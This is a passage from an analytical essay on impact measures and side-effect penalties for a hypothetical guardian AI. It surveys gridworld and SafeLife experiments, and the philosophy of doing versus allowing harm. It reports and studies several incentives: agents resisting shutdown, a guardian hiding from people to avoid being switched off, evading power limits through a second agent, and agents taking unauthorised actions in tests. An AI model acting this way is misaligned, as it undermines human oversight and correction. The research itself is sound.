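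Some versions of relative reachability were an exception in the vase world. They penalised only irreversible losses, and with them the agent left the vase alone after taking it off the belt, even under the never-acted baseline. It could always put the vase back, so taking it off incurred no penalty and there was nothing to offset. For a guardian, such a measure would penalise killing but not rescue, because a person who has been rescued can still die. This removes the incentive to kill the 10 survivors, though the guardian would still incur no penalty for letting them die in the first place.

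These conditions were favourable because the researchers chose β from eight values by seeing which gave the best hidden score, and the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. A guardian's designer would have no hidden score to check and would have to rely on the guardian's own forecasts of the world without it.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent extra reward for keeping possible future tasks within reach. The agent took the sushi in every round, because some future task might need it. They then added a baseline, so that the agent got extra reward only for tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing from the start, and it left the sushi alone. When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents a round. The agent using the network was less reliable at avoiding side effects. In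 the largest gridworld, it still caused about 1 a round, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

The paper also gives a formal test, which removes the task reward and lets W be the total extra reward that a policy earns. There is an incentive to interfere if W(π) > W(π′) for some policy π, where π′ is the baseline policy. The researchers proved that their method creates no such incentive in a world without chance events. Under this definition, departing from the baseline for the sake of the task doesn't count as interference. A guardian could therefore save S without this counting as interference, but the outcome would depend on how the designer had specified S and ε.

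### Later attempts

The 2018 experiments supported stepwise inaction. Because of the open door, the 2020 paper recommended returning to inaction from the start as the baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The designer would reward the agent for every moment the vase is whole, rather than for taking it off the belt. A guardian's survival requirement already works this way for anything in S.

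Lindner and colleagues found three faults with this remedy in 2021. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task also has a reason to resist being switched off. The last two faults apply strongly to a guardian, because its job never ends. Lindner and colleagues suggested drawing a causal graph and forbidding the agent to undo whatever follows from reaching its goal. In the town, what the guardian may undo then depends on how the designer words the goal. If the goal is "everyone is vaccinated", the 10 survivals and the 3 deaths both follow from it, and the guardian may not undo either. If the goal is "nobody dies of the disease", the guardian may give the antidote.

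Researchers also disagree about how to handle chance. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person when they would have knocked it over, and shouldn't break the vase itself when they wouldn't have. It must therefore compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, which they don't know how to do outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues, following Armstrong and Levinstein, would rather compare probabilities, because in a chaotic world any single imagined course of events soon differs greatly from the real one. For the town, this means that vaccination raises each person's chance of surviving the disease from 99% to 100%, and no particular person's survival counts as the deviation. But a guardian could still offset the change by restoring each person's 1% risk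 of death, which would kill about 10 people.

In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) reject the starting state as a baseline because they think it would lead to stagnation. They propose a compromise between the two inaction baselines, in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares its plan with doing nothing from the start of that period. The agent will close the door behind it, but it won't reverse changes from long ago that people may have come to depend on. Naiff and Goel think that even unwanted offsetting may not be too bad if it is short-term. That may be right for a vase, but in the town, a two-year period would be long enough for both the antidote and the killing of the 10, while a six-month period would be too short for the antidote.

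### What people would have done without it

If a comet were coming and there were no guardian, people would try to stop it themselves, so it seems natural to compare the guardian with what humans would have done without the AI. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a reference of this kind. Its "baseline value" is how well things go, by human preferences, if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on. An agent that does worse than this is harmful. How catastrophic it is depends on how far it falls towards "orthogonal value", the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want.

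Marklund and colleagues note that research on side effects uses inaction to constrain an agent, whereas they use it to grade results. Grading handles the 10 survivors well, because they make the town better than the baseline and not merely different from it. But it requires a full account of human preferences, which the guardian was meant to do without. It also works poorly when the alternative is extinction. Marklund and colleagues say their definition makes sense only if baseline value is above orthogonal value, and with a comet about to strike, the two might be nearly equal. A guardian that saved a few thousand people and ruined everything else could then count as beneficial.

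"Without the AI" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI was never deployed or that it was deployed but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues observe that these are different, since an agent's mere presence can influence the world. That influence hardly matters for a cleaning robot, but it could be one of the largest effects a guardian has.

Suppose first that the baseline is a world in which nobody ever built the guardian. People who know that the guardian will stop comets may close their own asteroid programmes. In the baseline they keep these programmes going and perhaps deflect the comet themselves, so the guardian's rescue matches the baseline and doesn't count as interference. A designer would want this result. But people may also run riskier experiments with viruses because they expect the guardian to catch any leak. Those experiments don't exist in the baseline, so the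 guardian lowers its interference score by shutting them down. The same is true of anything else people do because they know about the guardian, including founding a religion in its honour or campaigning against it, so it would get the lowest score by keeping its existence secret.

Suppose instead that the baseline includes a guardian that people know about but that does nothing. The designer must specify what people expect from it. If they expect help, they have closed their asteroid programmes and the comet kills them. If they know that no help will come, they have kept the programmes and may survive. But their expectations depend on the guardian's policy, π, so the designer needs π to define the baseline that the formula uses to select π. The designer could look for a policy that scores best given the expectations it creates, but there may be more than one. For example, it could be stable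 for people to stay careful while the guardian does little, and also for people to become careless while the guardian intervenes often.

It is also unclear which AI to remove. One reason to build a guardian is to stop somebody else's dangerous superintelligence, so a world without this guardian may well contain another AI, or no people. To remove every advanced AI, the designer would have to imagine a history in which research stopped and specify who stopped it.

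Marklund and colleagues mention a related 2021 proposal by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which compares an agent with one that hands every decision to a human. A human making the guardian's decisions would surely deflect the comet, so the rescue would no longer be a deviation from the baseline. But the baseline would then be whatever that person chose to do with a superintelligence's powers, which few people would call leaving the world alone.

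Even a clear baseline would become less useful with time. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather and so delay a conception by a few seconds, which produces a different child. After a century or two, probably nobody alive in the world with the guardian would exist in the world without it. A count of the people alive in only one world would then include everyone in each, and the guardian could hardly lower it by holding back. To prevent this, the designer has to decide which differences between the worlds should count.

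## How interference can be measured

Counting the differences a guardian makes is not a useful measure of its interference, because even lifting a finger can change who is born a century later. Weighting the differences by physical size doesn't help. Naiff and Goel retell an argument about an AI whose work leaves the Earth very slightly unbalanced, so that within a billion years the planets are far from where they would have been. Measured by physical size, killing every human is a trivial change in comparison.

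*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* looks for a measure of important impact. The measure should count an AI eliminating everyone as a great impact, but hardly count the US president's atoms being slightly further to the left than they would otherwise have been. It is difficult to write a formula that separates these cases without a full account of what people care about.

### Billions of coarse variables

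Armstrong and Levinstein use the same kind of penalty as the gridworld experiments, β times a measure of impact, R. This measure compares predictions about worlds in which the AI is on (X) with predictions about worlds in which it is off (¬X). To give ¬X some real probability, they would send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

They would then describe each world by a long list of coarse facts. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list would need millions or billions of entries. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI only estimates how they would turn out. One version of the formula is:

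R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w is the complete list of values in a possible world w, so R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any complete list. The entries needn't be valuable in themselves. The hope is that an AI can't take over the world without disturbing some of them, and that the penalty will stop it before it takes over.

R compares probabilities, so it leaves out effects that can't be foreseen. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because of the breakfast, the voter chooses Alice, and Alice wins. If the AI couldn't have predicted this, her chances were the same either way, and the breakfast counts as low impact. A superintelligence would foresee more, so R would exclude fewer of its effects.

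As written, though, the formula can miss an extinction. Suppose the list records whether humanity is alive and 100 weather readings, each equally likely to be high or low. Without the AI, humanity is alive and every combination of readings has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If the AI kills everyone and leaves the weather alone, each combination is still that improbable, so the probability of any complete set of values changes by no more than about 10⁻³⁰. R is practically zero, and adding more random variables makes it smaller. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula, and comparing each variable separately would give this extinction the highest possible score. But that works only because the list includes whether humanity is alive, or something that depends on it, such as stock prices.

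Critics raised a different problem in online discussion of the idea. In their example, an AI answers a question and the answer makes the reader sneeze. The AI foresees that the sneeze will prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so it destroys Florida itself, in the most hurricane-like way it can, to bring the variables back to their expected values. One reply is that the AI can always do nothing and score 0, so if the task is worth at most 1 point, it will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. A guardian can't fall back on doing nothing when the protected set is in danger, so it has a reason to push every variable back towards the baseline.

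### What an observer would learn

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how much somebody would learn about the future from being told that the AI was on. If its impact is low, this should be no more informative than many other facts. In symbols:

R = max over u′ and F of |E(u′ | F, X) − E(u′ | F, ¬X)|

Each u′ is a utility function from a large set, F is a collection of other facts about the world, and E is the expected value. The penalty is small only if switching on the AI makes little difference to the expected score on every function in the set. They suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a set likely to contain whatever humans care about. This requires less than a full account of human values, because nobody has to say which function is right. But the penalty won't protect a value that the set leaves out.

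Another version is based on whether anyone could detect the AI at all. If a person lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Suppose an ideal observer receives a random fraction ρ of all the information in the world fifty years from now. Armstrong and Levinstein use as R the smallest ρ at which the evidence favours "on" over "off", or the reverse, by ten to one. But a conspicuous AI can be detected with a small ρ, so the measure has to be reversed to serve as a penalty, for example to 1 − ρ.

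An AI with this penalty has a reason to hide. Armstrong and Levinstein encourage that to some extent, since they would seal the AI in a box where people can't see whether it is active, so that its mere existence changes nothing. That seems sensible for an AI that filters spam, but less so for one that runs the planet's defence.

### Keeping other goals within reach

The measure with the most experiments behind it is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, based on how actions affect an agent's other possible goals. Spilling paint in a factory makes it harder to achieve anything that needs a clean floor. An agent that keeps many goals within reach, even random ones, may therefore avoid damage that nobody told it about. They give the agent a set of extra goals, called auxiliary goals, and this reward:

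R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − β · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are three, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action changes their values to 10, 4 and 13. The sizes of the changes add up to 9, and 9 divided by 30 is 0.3. With β at 0.67, the penalty reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2 points.

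The penalty counts the gain of 3 as well as the loss of 6. An agent about to be switched off could increase its ability to reach nearly every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. With 30 random auxiliary goals, a perfect model of its world and a stepwise inaction baseline, it got the best result in all five. An ordinary learning agent did so in two, and an agent using relative reachability in three. Changing the baseline or penalising only losses made the auxiliary-goal agent fail at least one test. They expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the same baseline and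 also penalised gains, so the experiment supports those two choices more than it supports the use of auxiliary goals.

In a version that learned without a model, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into a corner. But when β was above 1, that agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the round and left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so finishing earned 1 point but brought a penalty of β.

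### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presents a harder test, called SafeLife, for measuring progress on side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, but nothing for green cells. A separate score, which the agent doesn't see, compares the green cells at the end with the pattern they would have formed without the agent.

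*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large, though nobody had chosen what the number meant. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue this goal and the last 3.9 million learning its real task with the penalty. Training on one harder task lasted an extra million steps. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

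| Task | Side effects, as a share of the other agent's | Reward, compared with the other agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

It is surprising that one meaningless goal worked this well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any single goal gives some warning of the damage. But the results are less secure than they look in the table. The researchers tested the agents in the environments they had trained them in. Also, in a separate series of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, rather than 28%.

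Another, simpler penalty applied to every cell that differed from the start. It prevented more side effects in two of the tasks where nothing appeared at random. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation worked better in a changing world, but it also depended on the penalty weight β. At five times the usual weight the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

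### Harmless waste and toxic waste

In 2021 Lindner and colleagues argued that all of these measures need some notion of value. Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for every kilogram of waste. It will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing β doesn't help, because the AI shuts the plant down if β is high and releases the toxin if β is lower. The same penalty would discourage an AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so without any drawbacks. Attainable utility preservation can distinguish harmful effects from harmless or good ones if the designer chooses suitable auxiliary goals, but then the designer is again specifying values and can get them wrong.

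They add that chaotic effects such as the weather make β hard to set. A large β stops the agent from acting, while a small one lets it act but may leave the penalty unable to distinguish a hurricane from a harmless change in the wind. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions, which is a concern for a guardian. Finding a good β by starting high and lowering it gradually is also difficult. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps and become dangerous at the next one.

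Another weakness is that attainable utility preservation measures only what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can evade a limit on gaining power by building a second agent that the limit doesn't cover, provided that it doesn't control the second agent. A guardian might gain little power itself while an agent it had built took control of the planet.

Later researchers have kept the form of the penalty but changed what it measures. Tong and colleagues, whose agent faced the drowning-child case in the previous section, penalised only losses. This avoids punishing improvements, but a penalty of this kind failed the off-switch test in 2019. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjust β after each observed failure. A guardian couldn't use this method to learn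 from a failure that caused extinction.

### Deflect the asteroid or warn people

A guardian with a fixed survival requirement has no β to tune, so the important property of a measure is how it ranks the plans that keep S safe enough. Suppose an asteroid one kilometre across will hit the Earth in ten years. The guardian can deflect it secretly, or it can warn governments and let them deflect it. Assume both plans are almost certain to work. Any baseline in which everyone dies would make the interference from both plans look enormous, so the baseline here is a world in which the asteroid was going to miss.

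| What the measure counts | Secret deflection | Warning | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force that the guardian itself applies | A push on a billion tonnes of rock | One message | Warning |
| All matter moved as a result | The asteroid | The asteroid, rockets and factories | Secret deflection |
| Changes in what people believe | Almost none | Nearly everyone learns of the danger | Secret deflection |
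| Decisions taken out of people's hands | Whether and how to stop the asteroid | Very few | Warning |

The first two rows are both physical measures, but they disagree because only one counts what people do in response. Such an asteroid weighs about 1.4 billion tonnes, and changing its speed by two centimetres a second takes about as much momentum as 600,000 cars have on a motorway. Sending a message takes almost none. If the guardian is responsible for everything that follows from the message, however, it must also count years of rocket launches.

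In the third row, the secret plan scores as less interference than the warning because the measure counts any change of belief, even the correction of a mistake. The warning would score better on a measure of how wrong people are, since the secret plan leaves everyone believing that no asteroid had been coming. The secret plan also scores better on the tests based on an ideal observer, because fifty years later the observer could learn of the warning from a single newspaper but might need very precise data on one asteroid's orbit to detect the secret push.

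The fourth row depends on what counts as an option. After a secret deflection, people are physically able to do everything they could before, and they haven't spent any money on rockets. The warning does better only if people must know about a choice to have it. Attainable utility preservation counts only the guardian's options, not people's. After a warning, governments might try to switch the guardian off or ask it to solve their other problems. Either would change what the guardian can achieve, so it would probably choose secrecy. It could also send the warning anonymously, and then people would make the decision without knowing who had arranged for them to make it.

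If governments had only a 98% chance of success and ε were 0.01, a warning alone wouldn't be safe enough. The guardian would have to deflect the asteroid itself, or warn people and be ready to step in. But when a warning alone and a deflection by the guardian are both safe enough, the designer's choice of measure determines whether people run their own defence or a guardian they have never heard of runs it for them.

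### Value-free, safe and useful

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has claimed more generally, in online discussion of these measures, that it is hard for an impact measure to be value-free, safe and useful at the same time. A value-free measure has a formula that doesn't depend on what humans want, a safe one rules out catastrophes, and a useful one still lets the AI do something worthwhile. Many people would go further and say that no measure can have all three properties. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna credits Shah with the point that a useful measure can't be value-free, and says she largely agrees.

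The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, gives a reason to think that whether a side effect is worth preventing depends on what people care about. Everything people do changes the weather a little, and nobody minds, but if somebody deliberately sent a hurricane into an important city, people would call that a side effect worth preventing. It is hard to say how the two differ except that people care about the hurricane.

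The measures described so far fit the claim fairly well. Counting kilograms of waste is value-free and lets the plant run, but it allows the toxin. Attainable utility preservation with a very large β is value-free and harmless in SafeLife, but the agent stands still. Training on a penalty alone can produce the same result. *RLVP* (2026) reports that success fell to zero in every run without a reward for completing the task. Armstrong and Levinstein's utility functions might be safe and useful, but only if they include what humans care about. Attainable utility preservation at its ordinary setting comes closest to an exception. It used no human values and earned good rewards, but it left between 28% and 75% of the side effects.

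Taking account of harm doesn't remove the conflict between safety and usefulness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty for that harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favours designed as traps, but the overall rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but the researchers had told the agents which harm to avoid.

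Defenders of value-free measures answer that wiping out humanity would take a lot of power, and that nobody has described an extinction that a good measure would score as low impact. Critics reply with an imaginary world in which people care enormously about being better than machines at the board game Go. In that world, the first program to beat them would be a catastrophe with hardly any physical effect. The example shows that no value-free measure can rule out everything people might consider terrible, though such a measure might still rule out extinction.

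This distinction matters for a guardian because its survival requirement already covers extinction. The designer needs an impact measure for everything else, such as whether people keep their cities, their customs and their say in what happens. Shah's claim is most convincing here. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests a simple substitute for detailed values, which is to assume that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. That assumption is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but a guardian does most of its work when the world is about to become much worse.

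### How well present systems keep to their limits

Current AI agents often do more than people have asked them to. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 286 tasks in several configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents did something they weren't permitted to do in 19.2% of runs, and having them reason for longer made almost no difference. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 models handling email, calendars and support tickets made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved what the user wanted. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked what the user meant.

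The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents to overstep, so these rates don't show how often agents do so in everyday use. Some of the overstepping was also harmless. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent which emails she could delete. The agent deletes several itself, all of them advertisements. They count this as a failure because the decision was hers, even though she lost nothing she wanted.

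Both teams specified which actions were allowed or forbidden in each task and checked what the agent did against that, rather than using an impact measure. They could do this because each task began with a person's request, but the Unobtrusive Guardian has no such request when it spots a comet.

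## Whether restraint can be told apart from improving the world

A guardian AI that isn't limited to carrying out a request needs a rule for when to intervene. Whoever writes that rule may also be deciding what kind of world there should be.

### The argument from foresight and power

The suspicion that standing back is just a crude way of choosing a better world rests on an argument with six steps.

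1. The guardian foresees, at least roughly, what will happen if it stands back.
2. It could prevent any particular part of that.
3. So whatever it doesn't prevent happens because the guardian let it happen, when it could have had something else.
4. To decide what to let happen, it needs a rule.
5. The rule puts some foreseeable worlds above others, so it ranks possible worlds.
6. An AI that improves the world also acts on a ranking of possible worlds, so the guardian is the same kind of AI with a simpler ranking.

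The first two steps are a matter of degree. A guardian that can forecast a week ahead has chosen much less of what happens than one that can forecast a century ahead.

Yudkowsky approached the same problem in December 2008, after the economist Robin Hanson accused him of trying to take over the world. He asked how Hanson, given unlimited power, would avoid taking over the world. If you do nothing, Yudkowsky wrote, you have left every sick person sick and every poor person poor when you could have helped. He quoted the computer scientist Peter Norvig: "Refusing to act is like refusing to allow time to pass."

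Yet Yudkowsky only half accepted the conclusion. In his view, murderers would still be responsible for their murders, and calling inaction a way of taking over the world would stretch the ordinary meaning of the words. He thought people who didn't trust themselves with the power would be right not to use it, but that there were better things to do with it.

He also pointed out that unlimited power removes excuses. The law protects everybody's rights, so it also protects a man called Fred who spends his days giving himself electric shocks. A power of unlimited precision could protect everyone except Fred, so anyone using it would need a reason that applied to Fred to protect him too. Someone who says "I leave it up to others" is still responsible for the consequences of that decision, and should at least explain how it differs from doing nothing. One commenter added that minimal intervention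 would antagonise everyone who wanted larger benefits.

Yudkowsky wrote that month in *What I Think, If Not Why* that he hoped for a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when nobody needed it any more. Somebody has to choose the better rules before the AI can fade, so this isn't quite least interference.

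He also refused to program this picture into an AI. He is strongly individualistic, and his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and did things on his behalf. But he held that programmers shouldn't give a friendly AI their personal values, and that its values should come from what humanity as a whole would settle on after reflection. By that standard, least interference is also a personal value, and a designer who builds it in decides for everybody that being left alone matters more than, say, a cure for ageing.

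Hanson thought Yudkowsky's alternative, an AI that follows a process for weighing everyone's wishes, had the same fault. He argued that wanting such an AI is still wanting something, and that many people would see the attempt to build it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy, and that "I choose not to control you" is not a form of control. Another commenter pointed out that Washington had personally crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, in which farmers resisted payments towards the new government's debt. Yudkowsky and the commenter both have a point, since a ruler who steps back is different from one who doesn't, but he still decides which rebellions to put down.

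### How little a ranking proves

The problem with the fifth step is that it is too easy to defend. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, treats every action as a choice between possible worlds, since each thing a person might do would bring about one particular world. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best. Philosophers have rewritten many rival theories in that form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* does this with the Ten Commandments by ranking the worlds in which the agent obeys them above those in which the agent doesn't, so that anyone who chooses the best available world will obey. The rule "interfere as little as possible" can be rewritten just as easily.

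But the same trick works on any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function could award 1 point for doing exactly what it does. Nobody would say that the creature is trying to improve the world. So the guardian's rule does rank worlds, but the sixth step doesn't follow from that. Brown makes a similar point about ethics: if we could rewrite every moral theory as consequentialism, consequentialism would be empty.

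Brown argues that some moral theories cannot be rewritten as forms of consequentialism. A theory may, for instance, allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong, whereas consequentialism always counts the best available option as right. The Unobtrusive Guardian would face such a dilemma over the laboratory virus if it had to both keep humanity alive and never interfere with people. A philosopher can leave the dilemma unresolved, but the machine will either interfere or not, so its designer has to decide which wrong is worse.

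Rules about an agent's own conduct are also awkward to rewrite as rankings of outcomes. Most people think Abe shouldn't break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But two broken promises are worse than one, so under a ranking shared by everybody, Abe should break his. To get the usual verdict, Abe needs a personal ranking in which his own broken promise counts for more than other people's. Unlike an AI that simply made the world better, a guardian with this sort of ranking would refuse to poison one person to stop two other poisonings.

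The third step still holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that only a confused person would find "I could have prevented it, but I did not" much like "I had nothing to do with it". The guardian is accountable for standing back, even if it never tried to pick the best world, so its designer needs a reason for it to stand back from ageing and unhappiness but not from comets.

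### Doing and allowing

Most people think it is worse to drown someone than to fail to save a drowning stranger. If they are right, a guardian that stands back is at least not doing the worse thing. According to the philosopher Philippa Foot, people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to put one in its way. Foot connected this distinction with rights, because it usually takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding help.

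The distinction works well as a limit on methods. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) discusses a case of Foot's in which a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide and can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must not do it. A guardian with the same principle wouldn't kill one carrier of a disease to protect five people.

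The guardian can't use the distinction between causing and allowing harm to decide which threats to stop. It would be allowing harm if it ignored a comet, a plague, old age or widespread misery, so the distinction doesn't explain why the guardian must act against the comet in particular.

It is also doubtful that a machine has the same permission to allow harm as people do. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm by appeal to rights, arguing that if people could injure someone whenever they stood to gain more than the victim stood to lose, the victim's body would belong to the community. The philosopher Fiona Woollard adds that people also need permission to allow harm, or their bodies and belongings would be at everyone else's disposal. A person who had to rescue others all day would have no life of their own, but a guardian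 has no such life to lose. The philosopher Frances Kamm notes that reasons based on the victim's moral status apply to machines much as they do to people, but that reasons based on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. The guardian could then be forbidden to do harm without having the usual excuse for allowing it.

Bennett thought that allowing harm seems less bad than doing it mostly because saving people is usually harder than not killing them. Where the two are equally easy, he saw no moral difference, and a superintelligence would find most rescues easy. On his account, an agent makes something happen if most of the ways it could have behaved would have prevented it. Suppose a lorry kills a cyclist. Almost any energetic action by a guardian AI in the preceding days would have shifted the traffic by a second or two and saved him, so by Bennett's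 test the guardian killed him by keeping still. In a case of Quinn's, if Henry keeps still, dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, while any movement would save him. Most people say that Henry lets Bill die rather than kills him, which suggests that Bennett's test is wrong.

A designer could instead ask what would have happened if the guardian had never existed. The philosopher Shelly Kagan tested this idea with a king who refuses to feed his starving younger brother. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by this test the refusal is killing, although the king plainly lets him die. Kagan tried several repairs. The last was to check whether the harm would still have happened if the agent had reacted differently. In every case of allowing harm it would not have, so the test no longer distinguishes allowing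 harm from doing it.

The verdict is even less clear when people have come to rely on the guardian. McMahan argues that if a firefighter puts a net under a burning building and an enemy of the person falling takes it away, the enemy kills that person. But he says that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection themselves and it either needs more effort from them or isn't yet in operation. A guardian that stopped deflecting comets after a century would therefore merely be allowing harm, even if everyone had scrapped their own asteroid defences because of it.

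MacAskill and Mogensen argue that distinguishing between doing and allowing harm may rule out nearly all action. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which changes who is conceived, and some of the people born as a result will cause fatal accidents. The drive will also prevent other accidents. But if reasons against doing harm outweigh both reasons against allowing it and reasons to do good, the lives saved don't make up for the lives lost, and we should do as little as possible. They find this absurd, and their preferred way out is to accept a highly demanding duty to do good over the long term. A guardian with that duty would have to try to improve the world.

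Charlotte Unruh gives a less demanding answer in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). In her view, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act, judged in advance, raises someone's risk of harm. As far as the driver can tell, the drive to the supermarket raises no particular person's risk. This is a good answer for people because they can't foresee the consequences, but a guardian that could name the cyclist who would die if it moved a satellite could not use it.

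### Four other places to draw the line

People who want a guardian usually want it to stop comets and laboratory viruses but leave people to deal with ageing and misery themselves. Natural plagues fall somewhere in between. The table shows what a guardian would do if it acted only against the harms in the first column.

| The guardian acts only against | Comet | Natural plague | Laboratory virus | Ageing | Misery |
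|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that people didn't cause | Acts | Acts | Stands back | Acts | Depends on the cause |
| Harms the victims haven't agreed to | Acts | Acts | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Losses that nobody can undo | Acts | Acts | Acts | Acts | Mostly stands back |
| Violations of rights | Stands back | Stands back | Acts | Stands back | Acts if someone wronged them |

None of the rows matches the pattern.

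Everyday morality gives some support to separating outside threats from human ones. The guardian would stop a comet but leave a mountaineer to her climb. *What have I done?* describes a terrorist who kills hostages because the authorities refuse to pay a ransom, and most people see a moral difference between him and the authorities. But the authorities can say that paying would encourage more kidnapping. If they could have freed the hostages safely by pressing a button, "the terrorist did it" would be a poor excuse, and the guardian can often prevent harm that safely and easily. Many disasters also have mixed causes, as when an army blocks the roads and turns a drought into a famine. And since nobody chose to make people age, this guardian would have to cure ageing while ignoring the laboratory virus.

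Consent works better as a test for the laboratory virus, because the people it would kill never agreed to the risk. It also separates a patient who refuses a drug from one who wants it. Quinn's defence of rights supports this, since it gives people a say over what others do to their bodies. But most people would probably accept a treatment for ageing and relief from misery, so the guardian would have more to do under a consent test. Consent also doesn't settle cases where people want incompatible things. If Susan wants to marry Paul and he doesn't want to marry her, the guardian can't make both happy without changing what one of them wants.

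A guardian that acted only against irreversible losses would stop a comet headed for Earth, but would let people elect a bad government if they could vote it out again. However, every death is irreversible, including death from old age, and so is some misery, since nobody can relive an unhappy childhood. What counts as irreversible also changes as the guardian becomes more capable. If it had stored human cells and could raise children from them, it might treat even human extinction as reversible.

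A rule based on rights can distinguish murder from a stroke, and a laboratory virus from a natural one. But it gives the guardian no reason to stop a comet, because a comet can't violate anyone's rights. Murder also poses a problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as "side constraints", limits on what an agent may do in pursuing its goals, rather than as goals to promote. If the guardian only has to respect rights itself, it has no reason to stop a murderer. If it has to minimise violations by everybody, it has a reason to watch every home, and perhaps to violate a few rights to prevent many more violations.

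In every row, the guardian treats ageing exactly as it treats the comet, so no combination of these four principles can separate the two. The comet would end humanity, while deaths from old age usually leave other people alive. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it comes from the choice of protected set and threshold. Someone has to judge directly that the survival of humanity matters in a way that the survival of each person doesn't.

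### The argument from ties

Suppose the designer has made that judgement and a comet is heading for Earth. The guardian finds 1,024 ways to deflect it, which differ in the time and direction of the push. All of them keep humanity safe enough and tie for the lowest interference score, so the formula ranks them equally.

Tied options still lead to different futures, since even a small difference in timing eventually changes who is born. The commenter who called friendly AI a straitjacket thought the problem would start when the AI had to choose between very similar worlds, and ties are the extreme case of that choice.

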